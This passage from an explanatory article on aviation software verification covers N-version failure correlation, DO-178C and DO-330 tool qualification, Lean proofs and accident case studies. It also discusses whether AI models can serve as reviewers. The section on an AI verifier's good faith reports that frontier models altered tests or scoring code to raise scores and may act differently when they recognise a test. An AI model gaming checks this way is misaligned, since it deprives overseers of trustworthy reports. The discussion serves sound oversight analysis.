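To find out how much overlap chance alone would produce, Knight and Leveson took each version's measured failure rate, *pᵢ*, and assumed independence. The probability that no version fails on an input is then

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

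and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

If failures were independent, the probability that two or more fail would be 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the measured rates, this is about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

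Several students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles, when the specification required them to compare the angles themselves at limited precision. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. A later analysis by Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that programs with different algorithms and logically unrelated faults could also fail on the same inputs. Those inputs were special cases that were hard to handle by any method.

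Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, especially Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the technique. They objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small, and that the development and testing lacked the discipline the technique requires. Their objections implied that better-controlled teams would share fewer faults.

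In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had claimed only that the versions of this program did not fail independently. They had warned against generalising the numbers to other programs, and had not concluded that N-version programming was useless. Later analyses of the same programs found that a majority vote among three versions was, on average, considerably more reliable than a single version, though much less reliable than if the versions had failed independently.

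The critics were right that one student exercise cannot show how often professional teams make the same mistakes, but it does show that working separately does not guarantee independent failures. A company that wants to multiply two failure rates therefore needs evidence that the failures are unrelated. DO-178C still recognizes separately written versions as one way to limit the effects of a software error.

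Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained mathematically, in 1985, why overlap is likely. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Even if two programmers work entirely separately, the probability that both their versions fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that two versions fail together if their failures are independent. The second, the variance, is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000, but they do so on one in 400.

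The same reasoning applies to an author and a verifier. If most people overlook landings on flooded runways, the verifier probably will too, whoever pays the verifier's salary. Both also work from the same requirement, so an ambiguous sentence can mislead them in the same way. Separation works best against individual slips, such as one programmer's misreading of "greater than". ("When a tool, a proof or an AI model does the checking" covers errors that AI models have in common.)

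Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the mathematics in 1989 to versions written by different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under the other. If they tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a reason for verifiers to work differently from the author, as NASA's analysts did when they turned the space station's English sentences into tables, which made the contradictory recovery actions much easier to find.

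## When a tool, a proof or an AI model does the checking

DO-178C allows a tool to take the place of the second person. Fatigue and deadlines don't affect a tool, but one fault in it can affect every project that uses it. If the coverage tool on the spoiler project wrongly reported that line 8 had run, the team would have no reason to look at that line, and the leftover bench switch could go into service. A developer who wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must therefore first produce evidence about the tool. Engineers call this tool qualification, and DO-330 sets out how to do it.

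### When a developer has to qualify a tool

*Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, explains that a developer must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step the certification process requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output. The qualification evidence should give at least as much confidence as the step the tool replaces.

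A compiler could introduce errors into the spoiler program while translating it into machine code. The team normally doesn't need to qualify the compiler, because testing the compiled program against the requirements checks the compiler's output. The team does need to qualify its coverage tool, because nobody checks by hand which lines the tests ran.

DO-178C assigns each tool one of five qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, based on the software level and which of three criteria the tool meets. The levels in the table come from Cofer, and the examples are invented.

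| Criterion | What could go wrong | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool inserts an error into the software | A generator writes the spoiler code from a design model, and nobody reviews the code | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool misses an error, and the team has also used its result to justify dropping a different check | An analyser finds that no calculation can overflow, and the team drops its overflow tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
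| 3 | The tool misses an error | A coverage tool reports which lines the tests ran | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The standard requires much less evidence for a coverage tool than for a code generator, because a code generator's mistake goes straight into the aircraft, while a coverage tool's mistake does harm only if the code also contains an error that a correct report would have exposed. Criterion 2 lies in between because one wrong result removes two layers of protection. Revision C added this criterion; DO-178B had distinguished only development tools from verification tools. The FAA circular requires a developer who qualified a verification tool under the old rules to requalify it if the new rules put it at TQL-4.

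At TQL-5, only the tool's user has work to do. The user writes operational requirements, which state what the tool must do on this project, and then tests the tool against them. For the coverage tool, one requirement might be to report every line that no test ran. The team could write a few small programs, work out their coverage by hand, and compare the results with the tool's. At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tool's developer must also meet objectives for how the tool was built, and Cofer describes these as essentially the same as those for airborne software.

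At the two strictest levels, the people who developed the tool should not write the test cases for its operational requirements, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE.

Qualifying a tool takes less effort at TQL-5 than at TQL-1, which gives developers a reason to qualify a checker instead of the tool whose output it checks. Cofer suggests qualifying a tool at TQL-5 that verifies generated code, rather than qualifying the code generator at TQL-1. Similarly, a complicated analysis program can write out its reasoning as a proof, and the developer can then qualify only a small, simple program that checks proofs. In both cases, nobody has to trust the complicated program. Cofer also considers having two analysis tools check each other's answers, but thinks at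 least one would probably still need qualification.

### What triggers requalification

A qualification covers one version of a tool, used for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarizes the rules for using the tool again:

- If the tool, its environment, its operational requirements and the required level are all the same, the developer can reuse the qualification.
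- If only the environment has changed, such as the operating system, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent and that the operational requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the developer analyses the impact and repeats whatever parts of the qualification the change has made invalid.

The size of the change matters less than its effect on the evidence. A new version of the coverage tool might have a completely redesigned report but produce the same results, while a change to one line of code might make the tool count a condition as tested when the program never evaluated it. The developer, rather than the authority, has to show that the old qualification still holds.

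### What a proof can replace

A test shows what a program does on one input, while a proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, has let developers use proofs as certification evidence since 2011. Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, describes its three conditions. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption.

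Soundness here is a property of the method, and the typical evidence for it is published, peer-reviewed papers. A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs, which the developer addresses through tool qualification.

Cofer describes how Rockwell Collins used this approach on software that controls which information appears on each cockpit screen. Engineers wrote the high-level requirements in English and translated them into formal logic. The low-level requirements were design models. A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, compared the models with the formal requirements. One of the software's five parts had about 1.5 × 10³⁷ possible states, far too many to test. Across all five, the engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors.

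Proofs of this kind can replace many of the reviews described in earlier sections, such as the checks that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and that requirements are consistent. They can also replace low-level tests and structural coverage, but the developer then has to show four other things:

- The proofs cover each requirement completely.
- The set of requirements is complete.
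- No output depends on data that it should not depend on.
- The program contains no code that can never run, or that should never run in this configuration.

The second item is stricter than DO-178C, which has no such objective. Developers who rely on proof also no longer get the warning that coverage gaps provide, so they need another way to find missing requirements.

The spoiler controller shows why. Suppose an engineer translates HLR-1 into logic as "if A is true and B or C is true, then the command is ON", but leaves out its second half, that the command must be OFF in every other case. A prover would correctly confirm this incomplete version for the whole program, including lines 7 and 8, because turning on the bench switch never keeps the spoilers down when they should deploy. If the engineer included the second half, the prover would report a counterexample in which the bench switch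 is on, the spoilers are armed, both struts are extended and the wheels are still.

No proof can establish that a formal statement means the same thing as the English requirement, so people have to review the translation. At Rockwell Collins, independent reviewers compared each formal statement with the original sentence. Assumptions need review too. If the engineer specifies that wheel speed is always between 0 and 250 knots, the proof will not cover a sensor that sends 300. If two assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them, and every property will appear to hold.

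A proof about a design model also doesn't cover later development steps. Rockwell Collins generated source code from its models and then tested that code conventionally.

### What the Lean proof checker settles

Mathematicians now also rely on an untrusted producer and a simple checker, as in Cofer's arrangement. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The author of a proof can be unreliable because the kernel rejects false steps.

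On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To compute the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible picks. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

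Computers calculate determinants quickly even for large grids. Valiant conjectured that no comparably short calculation exists for permanents. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's result. Any circuit that computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid by addition and multiplication needs at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. A polynomial such as *n*¹⁰⁰ equals 2^(100 log n), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ operations.

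*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version of the proof runs to about 73,000 lines in 324 files. The same AI model found the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof. Under DO-178C, an author could not verify such work alone, but here Lean's kernel checked the formal proof.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem matches what Valiant meant. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, points out that a person has to compare the theorem in Lean with the theorem in the paper and look for a missing condition or an altered definition. This is much less work than reading the proof, because it involves only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

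A reader would check, for example, that the definition of a circuit lets a calculation reuse its intermediate results. If it did not, the proof could still pass, but it would establish a limit on a weaker kind of calculation. The reader would also check which number systems the theorem covers. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the separation has to use a different polynomial.

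Mistakes that make a statement false tend to get noticed, because nobody can prove the statement. If someone had put the determinant's minus signs into the definition of the permanent, the claimed bound would have been false and no proof of it would have passed. It is more dangerous when a mistake makes a statement easier to prove, because the proof still passes. Lean's own conventions can cause such mistakes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 72 is 0, and "speed − 72 is at least 0" is true at every speed.

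In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 within hours. The mathematician Paul Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a key condition. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that without this condition the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof of this easier version was correct, but it brought the harder problem no closer to a solution.

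Such mismatches are common when nobody looks for them. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined 488 competition problems that researchers had used for years to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. In more than half of them, the formal statement differed from the English one because of errors or simplifications. Years of running provers on these statements had not revealed the full extent of the mismatches.

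### Testing an AI model against the same criteria

Suppose the spoiler team asks a language model to read each requirement with its test and report any test, like TC-4, that would pass on faulty code. If an engineer also reads every pair, the team is verifying the model's output and need not qualify the model. If nobody checks the model's answers, criterion 3 applies, and the team must qualify the model to TQL-5. If the team also stops measuring structural coverage because the model found the tests adequate, criterion 2 applies, and the required level rises to TQL-4.

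A language model seems unable to meet TQL-4, because its developer would have to show how its design follows from requirements. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody wrote requirements for them individually.

An AI model would be hard to qualify even at TQL-5, where the user only has to state what the tool does and test it. An operational requirement such as "report every inadequate test" would fail as soon as the model missed one. The team could specify a detection rate instead, but it would have to measure that rate on material like its own. A rate measured with one set of instructions is also a poor guide to the rate with another, as the effect of labelled examples in the study by Niu and colleagues showed.

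A model can give different answers to the same question, as Zietsman notes, so passing a test once does not show that it will pass again. A new version of a model also counts as a changed tool, and nobody can tell which abilities stayed the same by comparing the two versions' learned numbers. The team would therefore have to repeat all its tests. If the model runs on another company's computers, the team would also need that company to keep the old version available.

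Human reviewers would arguably fail these tests too. They overlook errors and give different answers on different days, and nobody has measured how much they miss. DO-178C accepts them anyway, on the assumption that a reviewer is likely to make different mistakes from the author and is trying to find errors. Researchers have tested both assumptions for AI models.

### How often models make the same mistake

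*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, since each question had four choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies made them.

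In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy.

These are multiple-choice results from models that are now old, and they don't directly measure how often one model approves another's faulty code. But like Knight and Leveson's experiment with human programmers, they make it unsafe to multiply failure rates as if the failures were independent. Suppose three AI reviewers each catch 40% of the flaws in a set of papers. If their misses were independent, all three would overlook about 22% of the flaws (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they all missed the same flaws, they would overlook 60%, and the second and third reviewers would add nothing.

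A model used as a judge can also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had several models grade the answers of others, and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. They still found a link after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to separate real quality from favouritism. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and both also favoured other models from their own families. Not every judge in the study did this. A developer who uses an AI reviewer would benefit from choosing one made by a different company than the model that wrote the work, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this will only partly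 solve the problem.

### How well AI reviewers find flaws in research

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 examples. Each error was serious enough to invalidate one of the paper's claims. They then asked five leading models of the time to locate the errors. The best, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

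Errors that real authors made may be harder to find. *SPOT* (Son and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the known ones. It therefore reported about 15 other errors for each known error it found, although some of those could have been real but unconfirmed. Across eight runs, it rarely found the same error twice.

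*ASMR-Bench* (2026) comes closest to AI safety research. Its researchers took nine machine learning projects and secretly altered the code, training data or settings so that each experiment gave a misleading result while still appearing to follow the method in the project's paper. Auditors then tried to distinguish the altered projects from the unaltered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated an altered project as more suspicious than an unaltered one 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair was right in 42% of cases. People working with AI assistance also struggled to detect the changes reliably, so replacing the AI auditor with a person would not have solved the problem.

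Newer models probably do better on all three tests. But even with a much higher detection rate, accepting a model's report of no flaw would mean relying on the model, because the report contains nothing specific to check. If the model does report a flaw, someone can check it by running a test or redoing a calculation. Under the criteria for tools, a team can therefore use an unqualified model to search for errors in addition to its normal reviews, but not to decide that the reviews are unnecessary.

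### Why an AI verifier's good faith is not a given

DO-330 is designed for tools that fail by accident. Testing a coverage tool on small examples is a reasonable way to find a bug, because nothing in the tool conceals it from the tester. An AI agent, however, may take a shortcut and report that it finished the work, and may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described shortcuts of this kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models, including OpenAI's o3, tried to raise their scores by altering the tests or scoring code instead of solving the task. The tasks involved programming and research, so the results do not show how often a model would falsify a review. But if a model falsified even a few reviews, the developer would not know which ones.

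A developer can rely less on trusting an AI agent by asking for evidence that a simpler program can check. A script can rerun a test that the agent reports as passed, and Lean can check the agent's proof of a theorem. No such program exists for a judgement such as "these requirements cover every hazard", so a person has to examine the reasons for it.

### What regulators and standards bodies say

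EASA (2026) applied the existing principle to AI-based tools in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that these tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. According to EASA, an organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA did not say how to qualify a language model. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists separate work on trustworthy AI tools in the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

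EASA's detailed proposals don't yet fill the gap. The rules it put out for consultation in November 2025 cover systems that learn from data, and generative AI is to follow later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. ("How aviation is adapting its rules to machine-learned components" covers these proposals, which mainly concern AI that operates on board or supports flight operations.)

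The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety includes a rule against personifying AI: "Treat AI as a tool, not a human." The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation. If the same rule applied to software development, an AI reviewer would fall under the rules for tools, and a named person would remain responsible for the result. Similarly, the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* already makes the agency's own employees responsible for reviewing all AI-generated content for validity, accuracy and completeness before they publish it.

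Outside aviation, the draft international standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Until such a standard is final, developers who use language models in certified work mostly treat them as unqualified tools. They label what a model produced, record who reviewed it, and verify it as they would human-written work. This keeps the evidence sound but limits how much time the model can save, because people still have to do the reviews.

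## What the safety record and the accidents show

Certified flight software has an excellent safety record, but nobody has shown exactly why. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no hull loss (an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing) on a passenger flight that anyone had ascribed to software failure. The industry had published no defect rate for Level A software, no comparison between the levels and no measurement of what any single objective contributes. Daniels worried that companies trying to cut costs could drop an objective without knowing that it mattered.

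Crash counts also omit the crashes that software prevents. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), half of all aviation deaths once occurred when disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely eliminated such accidents.

### Explanations for the record

Rushby thinks DO-178B is effective, probably because its rules come from experience and companies apply them diligently. But he also describes features of the industry that could deserve some of the credit:

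- Investigators look into accidents and incidents thoroughly, and their findings influence later standards.
- Airliners are much alike, and big changes come in generations 10 to 20 years apart, so a standard that changes slowly can keep up.
- Few companies make aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a culture of safety.
- Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem between two systems goes unnoticed.

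Backups may explain part of the record too. Aircraft carry duplicate systems, and pilots can often take over when a system malfunctions. Daniels cites a Boeing 777 that pitched violently near Perth in 2005 after a unit supplying its flight data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that aviation has relied on automation less than people think, and sees growing evidence that crews are getting worse at coping when it fails.

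A newcomer that meets every objective should produce equally safe software if the objectives are the main reason for the safety record, but not if experience and culture matter more. Rushby was already concerned in 2011 that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety culture and supervising them less closely than before. Researchers can't easily compare the results, because companies don't publish their internal data and outsiders usually learn about a fault only after it has caused an incident.

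### How much testing the target would take

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from rough arithmetic. Rushby repeats a derivation that assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems that could each fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible causes of a crash. Each must be rarer than about once in a billion hours for the fleet to have a reasonable chance of avoiding them all.

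Suppose a program fails with probability *p* in any given hour. It will run for *n* hours without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* once this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then corrected the fault, the count would have to start again, because the corrected program would be a new one.

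Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without a failure.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a possible short cut. Engineers can plot how a program's failure rate drops as they remove each bug, then extend the line to predict its future reliability. In one earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵ to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the line stayed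 straight, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the previous figure is a coincidence.)

Airline service doesn't supply enough hours either. At 3,000 hours a year each, the 22,000 jets in Daniels' count would need about 45 years to log 3 billion hours. Those hours would also cover many programs and versions, and pilots would be present to deal with some of the failures.

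Testing can support weaker claims. Nuclear regulators typically want evidence that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which by the same formula takes about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, nevertheless argues that developers should measure reliability where they can. Measurement isn't practical for every system, so standards are unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

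Rushby offers a way to connect the objectives to a failure rate. He calls software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software can't fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Rushby doesn't believe that no more than about one Level A program in a billion is imperfect, which is what would follow if the record really showed a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ and engineers assumed that any imperfect program would fail. By 2011 software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. He puts the overall failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He also thinks that testing the whole aircraft plausibly brings the chance that an imperfect program fails below 10⁻³. On those figures, DO-178B might reduce the chance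 of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. These are rough guesses, but they show how software can have a good crash record and still fail much more often than the target allows.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its launch sequence began, then broke up and exploded. Nobody was aboard. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

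1. Ariane 4 had a requirement to keep a ground alignment function running for a short time after lift-off, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the project kept the function to avoid changing software that worked.
2. The function converted several numbers to a format with a smaller range. Engineers identified seven variables that might not fit and protected four of them. They left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed that these values would stay small enough.
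3. One of the three depended on horizontal speed, which builds up much faster on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' requirements, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to check the assumption.
4. In flight the number became too large to convert. The specification said that a unit should shut down after any such error, because its authors had random hardware faults in mind and expected the backup to take over.
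5. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way.

The supplier had followed its specification. It had not tested the units on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. The project could also have found the problem in simulations of the complete flight, but these used software models in place of the real units.

Validation was therefore the first step to fail, because the requirements described the wrong rocket. Better trace links would not have helped, and the board praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents. DO-178 did not apply to Ariane 5 because it is a standard for civil aircraft.

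### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, shortly before it was due to land. The spacecraft had a sensor in each of its three legs to detect the surface, so that its computer could switch off the descent engines. These sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground.

Engineers knew about the false signals. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software was required to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe them specifically, and the designers failed to account for them. The program probably stored a false signal and shut off the engines at an altitude of 40 metres, when it began to use the sensor data. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

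A test of the whole lander could have exposed the fault, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals did not show up. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

This explanation is likely but unproven. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the investigating board found compelling evidence of early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. If the board is right, traceability failed between the system requirements and the software requirements, and the engineers' knowledge of the hardware never reached the programmers in a form they could use or test. The lander was not developed under DO-178 either.

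### Lufthansa Flight 2904

The invented spoiler controller's trouble on a flooded runway resembles a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so they flew faster than usual and banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind. By then the wind had shifted and was partly behind them.

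The right wheels touched down first. The ground spoilers followed the same rule as in the invented example, and reverse thrust required both struts to be compressed. The left strut stayed extended for about nine seconds, while the tyres skimmed over the water without spinning up. By the time the spoilers rose, the aircraft had used more than half of the runway. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

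The software did what its requirements specified, but the system requirements were wrong because their definition of "landed" did not cover this landing. Polish investigators gave the crew's decisions as the main cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor, so the accident was not recorded as a software failure even though it destroyed the aircraft. The A320 entered service in 1988, and its original flight control software was developed under DO-178A.

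Daniels cites this accident as typical. In most of the incidents compiled by Peter Ladkin, an aviation accident researcher, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading of the wing's angle to the airflow set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control software that pushed the nose down. After the pilots pulled the nose up, MCAS pushed it down again.

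Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesian investigators found that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis of how the function could fail. The rating also made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

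The rating in turn depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off at the same time. The US House transportation committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

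Review by a second party might have caught the error, but the FAA had delegated much of this work to Boeing employees. Some of them knew about the ten-second result and did not report it to the agency. FAA engineers also had incomplete information about MCAS, which Boeing had made much more powerful during development.

DO-178 covered the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but the mistakes with MCAS were in the hazard assessment and the system requirements, which developers take as given under that standard. Even a perfect set of requirements-based tests would only have confirmed that MCAS pushed the nose down when its one sensor reported a high angle of attack, as the requirements specified.

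Whether Daniels' 2014 claim still holds therefore depends on what counts as a software failure. MCAS met its requirements, but its behaviour brought down two aircraft. Passengers would probably call that a software failure, but the fair test of DO-178 is whether the program met its requirements.

Even on the first definition, the record is not perfect, because certified software on the 737 MAX failed to satisfy a requirement and still passed verification. The aircraft was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On most of the aircraft the warning did not work, because the display software wrongly made it depend on an optional feature. Boeing acknowledged that the software did not meet the requirement. It had discovered the error in 2017, before either crash, and put off the correction. The missing warning did not cause the Lion Air crash by itself, but the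 Indonesian investigators listed it among the contributing factors, since a working warning might have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when it pitched down without any command from its pilots. According to the US investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes accident records, the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another.

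Airbus identified a recent software version for these computers, L104, as a possible cause. On 28 November it told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and regulators in Europe and the United States made this mandatory before the next passenger flight. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need the change, at three hours of work each. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed the withdrawn version to improve safety by protecting against loss of control in flight.

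In an alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company said that L104 left the computers vulnerable to solar flares. High-energy particles can flip a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. But there was no burst of solar particles that day, and the Belgian space weather centre SIDC reports that most specialists consider a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause.

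Official findings are more cautious. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that, at worst, an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. The US investigators refer to a concern with the software's design, and their investigation is still open.

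Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners cope with bits flipped by radiation mainly by having several computers do the same calculation and compare results. Programs can add protection by keeping three copies of critical values. Daniels suspects that the L104 software update made a computer more sensitive to radiation by adding a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own, but says that outsiders can only guess. If so, the most likely gap is a missing requirement to protect the new data, because ordinary tests of the function's intended behavior would all pass.

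The recall also shows that a long service record proves little about a new version. A320s had flown for 37 years when this fault appeared. But the airlines could restore a known earlier version within days because DO-178 requires strict version control.

### Where the errors came from

| Case | Under DO-178? | Did the software meet its requirements? | Where the chain first broke |
|---|---|---|---|
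| Ariane 5 | No | Yes, as written | Requirements omitted the new trajectory |
| Mars Polar Lander | No | Unclear, because the requirement was vague | Between system and software requirements |
| Lufthansa 2904 | Yes | Yes | System definition of "landed" |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | Yes | Yes | Hazard rating and assumed pilot response |
| 737 MAX, sensor warning | Yes | No | Implementation and its verification |
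| A320 recall | Yes | Not yet known | Not yet known |

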